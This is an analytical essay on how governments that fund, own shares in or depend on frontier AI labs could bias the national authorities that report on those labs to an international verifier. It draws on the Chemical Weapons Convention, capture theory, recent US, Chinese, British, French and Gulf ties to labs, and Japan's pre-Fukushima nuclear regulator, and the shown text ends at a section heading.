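# Conflicts of interest when governments both regulate and sponsor frontier AI labs

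## What a national AI authority does and why its independence matters

A national AI authority is the body that a government would designate to collect information from the AI labs on its territory and report it to an international verifier. Several states would set up the verifier to check whether each of them keeps an agreement. As of early December 2026, there is no such verifier for AI and no agreement for one to check. Treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material already work through national bodies, and an agreement on advanced AI would probably do the same, because treaties bind states rather than companies. As a rule, only a government can make a company on its soil hand over records or admit inspectors.

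Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, though some countries might give that work to a state body. A government is a lab's sponsor if it funds the lab, owns shares in it, buys its models or depends on it for national security. The national AI authority would then have a conflict of interest, because it would report on the lab to other states while working for a government that wants the lab to succeed. How far those states can believe the reports depends a good deal on whether the authority is free to include findings its own government would prefer to keep quiet.

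### How one fact reaches the verifier

Consider the size of a training run, the long computation in which a lab adjusts a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data. Engineers measure it by the total count of arithmetic operations, which they can estimate as

C = N × p × u × t

where N is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip, u the share of that peak which the chips reach in practice, and t the running time in seconds. A lab that runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 40%, performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agreement obliges states to declare every run above 3 × 10²⁶. This run is over the line and the lab's engineers know it. Before the verifier knows it too, the authority has to ask the lab for the figure, arrange an inspection and send off a declaration, which is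 a formal statement of facts from the state to the verifier. The figure can go wrong at each of these points.

The amount of computation a lab reports depends on which stages of training the authority asks about. Labs first pre-train a model on general data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. Suppose pre-training took 60% of the operations. If the authority's form asks only about pre-training, the lab truthfully enters 2.1 × 10²⁶ and the run falls below the threshold. The verifier receives a correct answer, but the question was badly chosen because it left out the later stages.

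An inspector could check the lab's report against its chips, its electricity records and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. But the authority may help decide who inspects, which sites they see and how much notice the lab gets. If the lab split its run evenly between two campuses and the authority opens only one, a competent and honest inspector will confirm 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, half the actual total. The authority could also favour inspectors who lack the skill to read the logs, or a firm that depends on contracts from the same ministry.

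Even if the authority has the right figure, it can pass on a yearly total instead of a figure for each run, wait until the lab has replaced the model, or classify the whole file. Some of this withholding is legitimate, because the details of a run are trade secrets and the layout of a data centre is useful to an attacker. This makes abuse hard to spot, since outsiders can't tell whether an official removed a page to protect a secret or to protect the lab.

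Some of these distortions are easier to detect than others. When an authority alters a figure on the way to the verifier, anyone who obtains both documents can see that they disagree. When the authority's form asks too narrow a question, there is no such discrepancy to find. Other states would therefore do well to argue over the wording of the questions first. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem when it examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims, such as "The lab used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, counting every stage at every site" rather than "The lab trains responsibly."

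### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a model

The closest working example of the chain is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Its preamble states the aim of excluding "completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies compliance. Its inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants, since many substances that can kill people are also raw materials for plastics, pesticides or medicines.

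OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) explains that Article VII requires states to translate the treaty's prohibitions into national law and to designate or establish a National Authority. The OPCW says this body's job is to be the "national focal point for effective liaison" with the organisation and with other members. This involves a lot of paperwork. An Indian legal text on carrying out the Convention, available from Indian Kanoon, describes data that officials must gather continuously and to deadlines from industrial units all over the country. An international secretariat could hardly do that for every member by itself.

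Article VII does not require the National Authority to be independent. One of its seven paragraphs creates the authority and requires the state to notify the OPCW which body it has chosen. The others deal with matters such as criminal law, legal assistance between states, safety, confidentiality and cooperation with the OPCW. The article does not bar ministers from instructing the authority, set a fixed term for its head or give it its own budget. Nor does it separate the authority from a ministry that promotes the chemical industry, or entitle it to publish findings. A government may give the task to any office it likes. The United States gave it to the State Department, which is better suited to liaison than to oversight.

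The lack of an independence rule for National Authorities was probably deliberate. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the OPCW's Director-General, inspectors and other staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, so the drafters had such a rule available but applied it only to the international staff. Most likely, they saw the National Authority as the state's representative and expected the OPCW to check its statements.

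The Convention backs up this expectation in two ways that bear on the chain above. First, the treaty itself fixes most of what states must declare about industry. A plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War poison gas also used to make plastics, must be declared whatever the national authority thinks. The text did leave open how dilute some mixtures could be before they no longer counted, and for years states set different thresholds. Second, the Convention provides for inspections on the ground, including what the Indian text describes as challenge inspections "at short notice on any facility or location". A state may refuse an individual inspector in advance, but it cannot pick the team.

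An agreement on AI could copy Article VII word for word. Whether it should is more doubtful, because the fields differ in two ways.

One difference between chemical and AI declarations is the size of the government's stake. Most plants in a chemical declaration are private businesses that matter little to the cabinet, so an official loses nothing by reporting one correctly. An AI declaration would cover a handful of labs, some of them central to national strategy. The better comparison is the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention under which states declare their own weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme its government had run. The OPCW then spent more than a decade investigating gaps and inconsistencies in that declaration.

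The verification tools also differ. A chemist can sample a pipe and find out what was in it, even if the declaration is wrong. Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to verifying claims about AI, and report that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. As long as that holds, an AI verifier would have to rely more on what national authorities tell it than the OPCW does. The independence of those authorities therefore matters more in AI than it did in chemistry, and copying the chemical text would leave out any requirement for it.

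### Regulatory capture and sponsor conflict

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Governments can do things for an industry that companies cannot do for themselves, such as paying subsidies or keeping out competitors. A small industry with a lot at stake will use votes and money to get these favours, while the public will not organise to stop it because the cost per person is tiny. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. One of his tests used the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, while states where railways carried freight over short distances, and so competed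 directly with trucks, tended to be stricter.

Stigler's version makes capture rather easy to allege, since almost any rule benefits somebody in the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), as regulation that consistently turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To show it, an investigator has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry worked for that shift. It is not enough that a regulator is lenient, mistaken or short of staff.

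Suppose an AI authority's minister has told voters that a certain lab will secure the country's future. The lab never lobbies the authority or asks it for anything. But the official who drafts the form knows where the authority's budget comes from and what a finding of non-compliance would do to the minister, and so drafts it narrowly. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this is not capture because the industry did nothing, but the verifier still gets the same wrong figure that a captured regulator would have sent.

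This is a sponsor conflict, a clash between a government's duty to report on a lab and its interest in that lab's success. The pressure comes from the authority's own government and doesn't require lobbying. An investigation that looks only at lobbying records and at officials who take jobs in industry will miss it, and a reform that regulates only lobbying and those job moves will leave it in place. Sponsor conflict and regulatory capture can occur together, as they did around Japan's nuclear regulator before the 2011 Fukushima accident, and a lab that already has a minister's sympathy will need little effort to lobby successfully.

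The theory of capture also fits badly for a second reason. It measures a regulator against the public interest, but an international agreement involves more than one public. A government could sincerely believe that a low figure serves its own citizens because a rival learns less from it. The people who lose by it live abroad and do not vote in that government's elections. Domestic courts, newspapers and parliaments sometimes expose a captured regulator, but they have less reason to expose an official who misled foreigners to the country's advantage.

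The usual remedy is independence, which can be formal or actual. Formal independence is protection in written law, such as a fixed term for the head of the authority, a separate budget or a bar on ministerial instructions. Actual independence is the authority's freedom in practice to reach and publish findings that its government dislikes. A director with a secure five-year contract may still never publish anything critical, while a body with no legal protection sometimes speaks freely because the current minister tolerates it, then stops when the minister changes. Anyone can check formal independence by reading the statute, but actual independence is visible only when the authority publishes a finding that hurts the government. A long record without such findings is hard to interpret, because the labs may have behaved well or the authority may have kept quiet.

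### Where international talks stand in late 2026

China and the United States, the two countries whose labs matter most, are talking about AI but have not agreed on anything that an authority could report on. Their officials met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed and ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did agree to a standing dialogue, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The Associated Press called the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement on the summit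 "light on details" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a dialogue in Shenzhen at which the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to the official Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and Trump listed "super intelligence" among the fields for more cooperation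 (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026).

The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither the Chinese account nor the Reuters report mentions a session of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working alert channel. The planned November round has therefore produced a pledge with no published way to check it. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

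Even a working incident channel would be modest compared with the chemical treaty's chain of regular declarations and inspections. It would carry only what a government chose to disclose after something had gone wrong. The sponsor's conflict of interest is also visible in the talks themselves. When Bessent announced the military pledge in an interview, he also argued that American labs must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both positions may be right, but an official who holds the second has a reason to hope that any American declaration will be reassuring. China's officials have put the AI dialogue under trade talks, where they too have an industry to defend.

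Britain has proposed going further. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Much depends on whom the checks are independent of. A government institute that tests a lab's model is independent of the lab, which addresses the worry about capture, but not of the government.

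No state has yet named a national authority for AI, but some existing bodies are plausible candidates. The obvious one in the United States is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was first called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. China's most likely candidate is perhaps the Cyberspace Administration, where companies must register many of the generative AI services they offer to the public.

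## Listing what a government stands to gain or lose from the labs

CAISI, UK AISI and the other candidates all work for governments that want something from the labs. Anyone designing a national AI authority, or deciding whether to trust one, should begin by listing those interests. This mostly involves reading company filings and contract notices, and the resulting list helps predict which findings officials would be most reluctant to share with other countries.

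An inventory of interests needs one entry for each link between the government and a lab. The entry should give the size of the interest, the office that would bear a loss and the kind of finding that would cause it. It should also record whether officials have a reason to want a good or a bad report on the lab, because both happen. The authority should not compile the inventory alone, since its staff would be listing their own employer's interests. Other states can do much of the work from public records.

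| Interest | Who would feel a loss | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and rights to shares | Treasury, or the ministry that made the deal | Company filings, deal announcements |
| Grants and subsidised computing | Ministry that awarded them | Budgets, award notices |
| Procurement | Departments that use the models | Contract databases |
| Military or intelligence reliance | Defence ministry, intelligence agencies | Mostly secret; court cases and published orders help |
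| Expected growth and tax | Finance ministry | Economic forecasts |
| Prestige against rivals | Head of government | Speeches, national strategies |
| Officials' own holdings | The official and close family | Financial disclosure forms |

Entries in such a list go out of date quickly. In June 2026, Huddleston and DeHaven reported in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that the US government had taken stakes in more than 20 companies. By late October, the number had reached 40, according to DeHaven (2026) in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*. Officials who updated their list once a year would have missed much of this increase.

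### Shares in labs and their suppliers

A government that owns part of a company loses money when bad news lowers the company's value. The United States began buying shares on a large scale in August 2025, when it acquired 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. That gave it 9.9% of the company and made it the largest single shareholder (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*). Much of the money came from grants the government had promised Intel but not yet paid. It has since bought stakes in companies working on critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy.

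Government shares in companies that supply the AI industry, such as Intel, also belong in the inventory. An international agreement that limited training runs would probably reduce demand for AI chips and for the power stations that supply data centres. A government with shares in chip or power companies would therefore have a reason to prefer loose limits and reassuring reports, even if it owned no part of any lab.

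The figure of 40 comes from the *Government Ownership Dashboard* of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes state ownership and tracks the deals closely. The dashboard counts each company once, however small the stake. It includes deals that the parties have announced but not completed, as well as warrants, which are rights to buy shares later on agreed terms. It leaves out investments under the established programme of the government's development finance agency, because Congress expressly authorised those in 2018. The figure therefore differs from the number of companies in which Washington owns ordinary shares today.

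Cato's broad definition is the right one for an inventory, because a government that owns no shares can still have a stronger financial interest in the share price than an ordinary shareholder. Suppose a government holds a warrant to buy shares at $20 and they trade at $25, so that using the warrant would earn it $5 a share. If a critical report lowers the price by 5%, to $23.75, an ordinary shareholder loses 5%, but the government's gain falls by a quarter, to $3.75 a share.

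The dashboard also covers the "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the government veto certain business decisions but gives it no conventional economic interest. A golden share in a lab would create a different kind of conflict, because ministers who could have stopped a training run and chose not to would be partly to blame for it. Any finding against the lab would therefore also reflect on them.

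As far as is known, the US government has come closest to owning part of a frontier lab in talks with OpenAI. On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and had proposed that other American AI firms do the same. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the talks, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, and neither side appears to have announced a deal by early December, so an inventory should list the stake as proposed rather than held.

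A week before the story appeared, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Anthropic, a rival lab, had just suspended its most advanced models because of a government order. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that no equity deal between Washington and an AI company could take place on ordinary market terms, since the government controls so much of what the company needs, including contracts and regulatory approvals. That seems right, so an offer of shares may indicate how much the lab depends on official goodwill.

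### What a 5% stake could cost

The size of a shareholder's conflict is easy to estimate. If a government owns a fraction s of a lab worth V, and a finding cuts the lab's value by a fraction d, the treasury's loss is

L = s × V × d

If a lab were valued, for illustration, at $1 trillion, a 5% government stake would be worth $50 billion. A finding that lowered the valuation by 5% would cost the treasury $2.5 billion. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the forerunner of CAISI, the testing centre that might have to report such a finding. The loss would equal 250 years of funding at that rate, or 125 years if the lab were valued at half as much.

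Hiding the finding is also risky, because investors may punish a cover-up harder than the original breach. Suppose exposure would cut the lab's value by 15% and cost the treasury $7.5 billion. On these invented numbers, concealment pays on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. That threshold is d, the fall in value from disclosure, divided by the larger fall from exposure, so a bigger stake raises both the possible gain and the possible loss from concealment without changing the threshold.

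Officials are unlikely to do this calculation on paper, and the estimate is useful mainly for ranking interests. A verifier can use it to see, for example, that a 5% stake would matter far more than a research grant of a few million dollars.

### Grants, contracts and military reliance

A ministry that gives a lab a grant has to defend that decision to parliament and the press. A finding that the lab broke an international agreement would make the decision look careless, so officials might delay the finding until the funding period ends or describe a breach as a technical matter. If the state subsidises computing, the lab may train its model on a state-owned machine. The authority would then be inspecting its own government's data centre, and the logs it needs would belong to another department. Grants can also change form, as Intel's did when they became shares, so the inventory should keep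 the history of each entry.

Procurement looks modest beside the $2.5 billion loss in the example above. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than a tenth of that loss. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed its contract that July.

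The government's interest is larger than the money suggests, because a department that has built its work around a model needs that model to stay available and unchanged. Suppose an authority finds that a lab trained a model above an agreed limit, and the remedy is to withdraw it. The department that relies on the model will argue for an exemption or a long delay, and the authority answers to the same government as the department.

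Military users have the strongest version of this interest and the best means to act on it. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 barred AI vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American forces depend on unless the government approves first. The rule is meant to stop a system from changing in the middle of an operation, but it could also leave a lab unable to obey an international finding without the consent of its own defence ministry. Any state that proposes withdrawing or retraining a model as a remedy should check early which domestic rules could prevent it.

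Defence and intelligence agencies can also classify what they use, so a declaration might omit a training run for a secret customer. The inventory will always have little detail about such work. A practical substitute is to record what share of a lab's computing the authority cannot discuss, because a large or growing share is informative even without the details.

### Growth, tax and prestige

Shares and contracts give a government a stake in a particular company, while hopes for growth and tax revenue give it a stake in the whole industry. Those hopes are therefore less likely to make an official soften a report on one lab and more likely to affect the rules that apply to all labs. A finance ministry that expects revenue from AI to fund pensions has reason to want a high threshold for declarations and a narrow definition of a training run.

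A government cannot sell this interest or put it in a trust. Every government with a successful AI industry will have it, and other states can only take it into account, which gives them another reason to negotiate the definitions themselves.

The effect of prestige is harder to predict because it can distort a report in either direction. A government that wants to look safe will prefer a low figure for computing power. A government that wants investors and rivals to believe it is ahead may prefer a high figure, and one that has fallen behind may want to hide how little its labs are doing. The US Treasury secretary's view that American labs must stay in the lead came up in November's talks with China, but that view doesn't show which way an American report would lean. A verifier should therefore find out what a government has recently boasted about and check the related figures first.

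### What officials own themselves

An official's private investments can create a conflict of interest where the state has none. The best-documented case is President Trump's. In a single filing in 2026, he disclosed 3,711 trades, almost entirely in company shares. According to the news site NOTUS, he has bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of stock in companies his administration regulates, including Microsoft, Intel and Palantir. Some of this stock carries an indirect interest in a lab. Microsoft, for instance, held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab reorganised in October 2025, so a bad report on OpenAI would also cost Microsoft's shareholders money.

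Accounts differ on how much control Trump has over these investments. Fortune (2026) reports that his son Eric told critics the family's assets are in a blind trust and follow broad market indexes. NOTUS points out that the portfolio cannot be a blind trust, because the president has certified that he knows what is in it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s 3,711 Trades Point to Multiple Stock-Market Strategies* (2026) found overlapping strategies, often based on indexes, and concluded that the pattern could not be interpreted definitively. Trump says that outside firms handle the investments and that no president can realistically step aside from every decision that might affect his finances (Axios' *Democrats plot subpoena storm over Trump's $2 billion gold rush* (2026) gives his defence more fully).

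The dispute over who placed the orders matters less for an AI authority than for a prosecutor, because everyone who works under the president can read the disclosure and see which companies are in it. An analyst about to report that one of those companies broke an agreement can feel uncomfortable without receiving any instruction.

American law makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and vice president. A president could therefore keep shares in a lab while having the power to dismiss the head of an AI authority, who would have to sell such shares or step aside. The inventory should cover everyone who can hire, fire or overrule the authority's leaders.

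The list should also cover officials' close relatives. A report by Senate Democrats, a partisan source that cites the Washington Post here, describes more than a dozen defence start-ups in which the president's sons invested. The firms have reportedly won at least $3.2 billion in government business since the investments. The sons may have picked companies that would have won the contracts anyway, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But it would still be enough to make a foreign government doubt a US government report that found no problems at one of these firms.

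### Ties in China, France, Britain and the Gulf

In April 2021, a state-owned entity took a 1% stake in the main domestic company of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and has since become one of China's leading AI developers. The stake came with the right to appoint a director. One of the entity's owners is an investment fund that the Cyberspace Administration set up. The Cyberspace Administration is the body most likely to become China's AI authority, so it has a financial connection to a company it would have to report on. The stake is worth little as an investment, and the board seat probably matters more. It could give the regulator knowledge of the company's plans, but also make it partly responsible for them.

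France's interest is closer to that of an ordinary investor. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, invested in the Paris lab Mistral in its September 2025 funding round. France has few other companies that could claim to compete with the American and Chinese leaders, so the prestige at stake likely matters much more than the bank's money. Constantin adds that Mistral has been building models for defence, which would give the French state another reason to protect it.

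Britain has no comparable stake in OpenAI, but the two signed a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding in July 2025. OpenAI agreed to explore investment in British data centres and the use of its models in public services, and to share more technical information with UK AISI. All of this may be good for Britain, but the same document covers both the investment ministers hope to attract and the access government testers need, so a dispute over a test result could put the investment at risk. UK AISI would be in a stronger position if its access came from a separate agreement or a statute.

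The Gulf states have a different role, as investors and hosts of data centres. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, was one of the first equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, in January 2025. Later that year, OpenAI and its partners announced a large Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates would not report on OpenAI's American training runs, but it would have to declare the computing on its own soil. It might also sit on the verifier's governing board and vote on whether to inspect a company in which it has invested. An inventory should therefore include states that receive reports as well as those that write them.

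### The argument over public ownership

Some people regard a government stake in an AI lab as a remedy for the public's lack of influence. The simplest argument for a stake is financial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Vice President JD Vance has expressed a broader worry about distribution, warning that communism will result if all the new wealth goes to one segment of the population. President Trump has said he is exploring ways to give the public a share of the leading companies.

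Senator Bernie Sanders also wants the government to have control. His proposed bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to Huddleston and DeHaven, who oppose it. The government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) argues for something similar on historical grounds, saying that the public has always had to wrest essential technologies from purely private control.

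Of the arguments for a government stake in a lab, access to information bears most directly on verification. A government-appointed director would see accounts, plans and safety reports that a regulator might struggle to get, and could in principle pass the relevant facts to the regulator. The Intel deal gives little support to this argument, because Intel announced that the government's holding would be passive, with no board seat and no special rights to information. A government can also require a lab by law to report how much computing it uses, without owning a stake.

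Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, object that government shareholding would make Washington regulator, shareholder and policymaker at once. In an earlier article, they suggest that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company the state partly owns. They also expect procurement offices to favour such companies. Their precedent is the rescue of General Motors and Chrysler in 2008 and 2009, when politicians lobbied the state-backed carmakers over which dealerships and factories to close. This is decent evidence that public ownership attracts political pressure, but weaker evidence that safety regulators are lenient towards companies the state owns, which is what matters for an AI authority.

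The US government has a financial interest in the labs even without owning shares, as a defender of public stakes could point out. The federal tax on company profits is 21%, so once a lab is profitable the treasury already has a larger claim on its earnings than a 5% stake would provide. But owning shares in one lab also gives the government a reason to favour it over its competitors. If customers move from that lab to another American one after a critical report, the government can still collect much of the tax revenue from the second lab, while its shares in the first lose value.

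OpenAI's suggestion that every leading American lab hand over a similar stake would largely solve the domestic problem of favoritism, since a government with 5% of every lab would have no reason to prefer one to another. But that government would also have a strong reason to present them all as compliant, so the arrangement would not help foreign readers of its reports. On balance, a state that expects others to rely on its authority should share the gains another way, such as through a tax, or at least give the shares to a fund that ministers cannot direct.

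The government's interest will probably outlast the current administration. DeHaven quotes Daleep Singh, a former adviser to President Biden, who wants to "institutionalize industrial policy". Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are looking ahead to the 2028 election and already considering how they would use the stakes for their own goals.

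### Labs that have fallen out of favour

So far the danger has mostly been leniency. But a government can also want a lab to fail a test, or at least not mind if it does, and its relationship with a lab can change in a few months. Anthropic was a Pentagon supplier in July 2025, and by March 2026 it had been declared a security risk.

The dispute was over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from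 the later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority took seriously the possibility of a constrained model shutting down during a military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage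 a product or steal data, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to hear the case again. The request was still open on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The Pentagon was already replacing Anthropic. In September its chief technology officer said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest should follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon can evidently replace a lab it relies on when other suppliers are available, which mildly eases the worry that military reliance stops the government from acting against a lab.

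The episode is the best recent guide to how much a government can harm a lab it dislikes, although it was about procurement and nobody had asked an AI authority for a report. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the original contract. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that the government could have cancelled the contract and chosen another vendor. It may have gone further because of a real security concern, as the appeals court accepted, or because it wanted to punish Anthropic, as Judge Lin found. Two courts with access to the evidence disagreed about the motive, so a foreign verifier reading a harsh report would have little hope of telling whether it reflected a security concern or a wish to punish.

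An AI authority under the same pressure could save its broadest questions and shortest-notice inspections for the disfavoured lab. Even if every statement in the resulting file were true, the comparison between the labs would be worthless. The temptation would be greater if the government also owned part of a competitor, because customers who left the disfavoured lab might go to the competitor.

An inventory of the government's interests in each lab can help outsiders judge an authority's record. A report that criticises a national lab is little evidence of independence if the government already wants to hurt that lab. The authority's treatment of the labs that the government has most interest in helping is better evidence. A verifier can ask for the questions sent to each lab, the number of inspection days, the notice given and the time taken to forward a finding, and compare these with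 the inventory. If labs with state shareholders or large military contracts consistently get fewer questions and longer notice, the authority should have to explain why.

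## How Japan's nuclear regulator failed before Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, three reactor cores overheated and melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which should have made TEPCO prepare for such an event, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

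Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, had a legal mandate, trained inspectors and a favourable 2007 review by foreign experts. A national AI authority could be in much the same position. Investigators later reconstructed NISA's failure in unusual detail, most fully in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), written by a parliamentary commission known as NAIIC. Many of the commission's findings concern ordinary office practice, such as who drafted the reasons for a rule and who could move a deadline.

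### A safety agency inside the energy ministry

The government created NISA in 2001 as a special agency under the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which helped set energy policy and promoted nuclear power. Both belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). NISA examined applications to build reactors, but the METI minister signed the licences. By law, the minister had to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), in the Cabinet Office, wrote many of the safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing work.

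The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safety standards and sends expert teams to review national regulators. Its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes two kinds of staff at NISA. METI recruited "policy makers" from university and usually moved them to another of its departments after two or three years. "Experts" joined in mid-career, mostly from the private sector, including reactor manufacturers and operators, and tended to stay.

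A policy maker who spent three years regulating reactors would probably return to a ministry that wanted those reactors running, where colleagues would remember a costly order to shut one down. The regulator's technical experts understood the plants better, but many had learned about them at the companies they now regulated. The reviewers also warned that rotation made it hard for inspectors to gain experience. An official 18 months into the job who has to judge a tsunami study will depend heavily on the company's engineers to explain it.

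METI also had its own reasons for calling existing plants safe. Japan had expanded nuclear power after the oil shocks of the 1970s to secure its energy supply, and officials had assured the towns near the plants that accidents would not happen. Any strict new rule raised the question of whether the old reactors had ever been safe. Opponents of nuclear power could raise it in court, so the regulators and the companies shared an interest in avoiding the question.

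In one of the commission's examples, no company seems to have applied pressure. In 2006, the NSC began revising its guidelines on nuclear disasters to match new international standards. It worried that residents who had heard for years that the plants were safe would ask why they needed more protection, and would also begin to doubt a government project to burn plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. The NSC therefore did not substantially adopt the standards, and it was still revising its guidelines when the accident happened. Fewer than 15% of the evacuees who answered a later survey said they had received any evacuation training for a nuclear accident.

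Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had a sponsor's conflict of interest even though it was outside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Moving it to another part of the government had not removed its concern for a national project.

### Falsified records at TEPCO

In August 2002, NISA announced that TEPCO appeared to have falsified inspection and repair records in 29 cases, some involving cracks in reactor parts. The company's president resigned, and by the following April TEPCO had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

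NISA learned of the falsification from workers' reports, not from its own inspectors. After a fatal accident at a uranium plant in 1999, Japan had set up a legal channel for nuclear workers to report problems directly to the regulator. The IAEA reviewers counted about 36 reports by 2007, several of which revealed wrongdoing, including data falsification by TEPCO. They praised the channel and urged NISA to keep it.

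According to press accounts of the scandal, an engineer who had inspected Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric wrote to the authorities in 2000, and officials gave the engineer's name to TEPCO and asked the company to investigate itself. The IAEA reviewers do not mention this in their description of the reporting channel, so it is reported but not established. If it is true, the regulator exposed its best source to the company that source had accused. An AI lab's employees would also have to weigh that risk before contacting an authority.

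Japan made reforms after the scandal. From 2003, operators had to include quality assurance in their safety programmes, and NISA began to inspect how companies ran their plants as well as the condition of the equipment. METI later ordered an investigation across the energy industry. Interviews with many employees revealed more old cover-ups, and the IAEA reviewers called this successful fact-finding. NISA told them it had seen no sign of new cover-ups since it improved its inspections and stationed inspectors near the plants. Even if that was right, NISA continued to leave some of the most important safety decisions to TEPCO after learning that the company had hidden defects for years.

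### Leaving safety decisions to the operators

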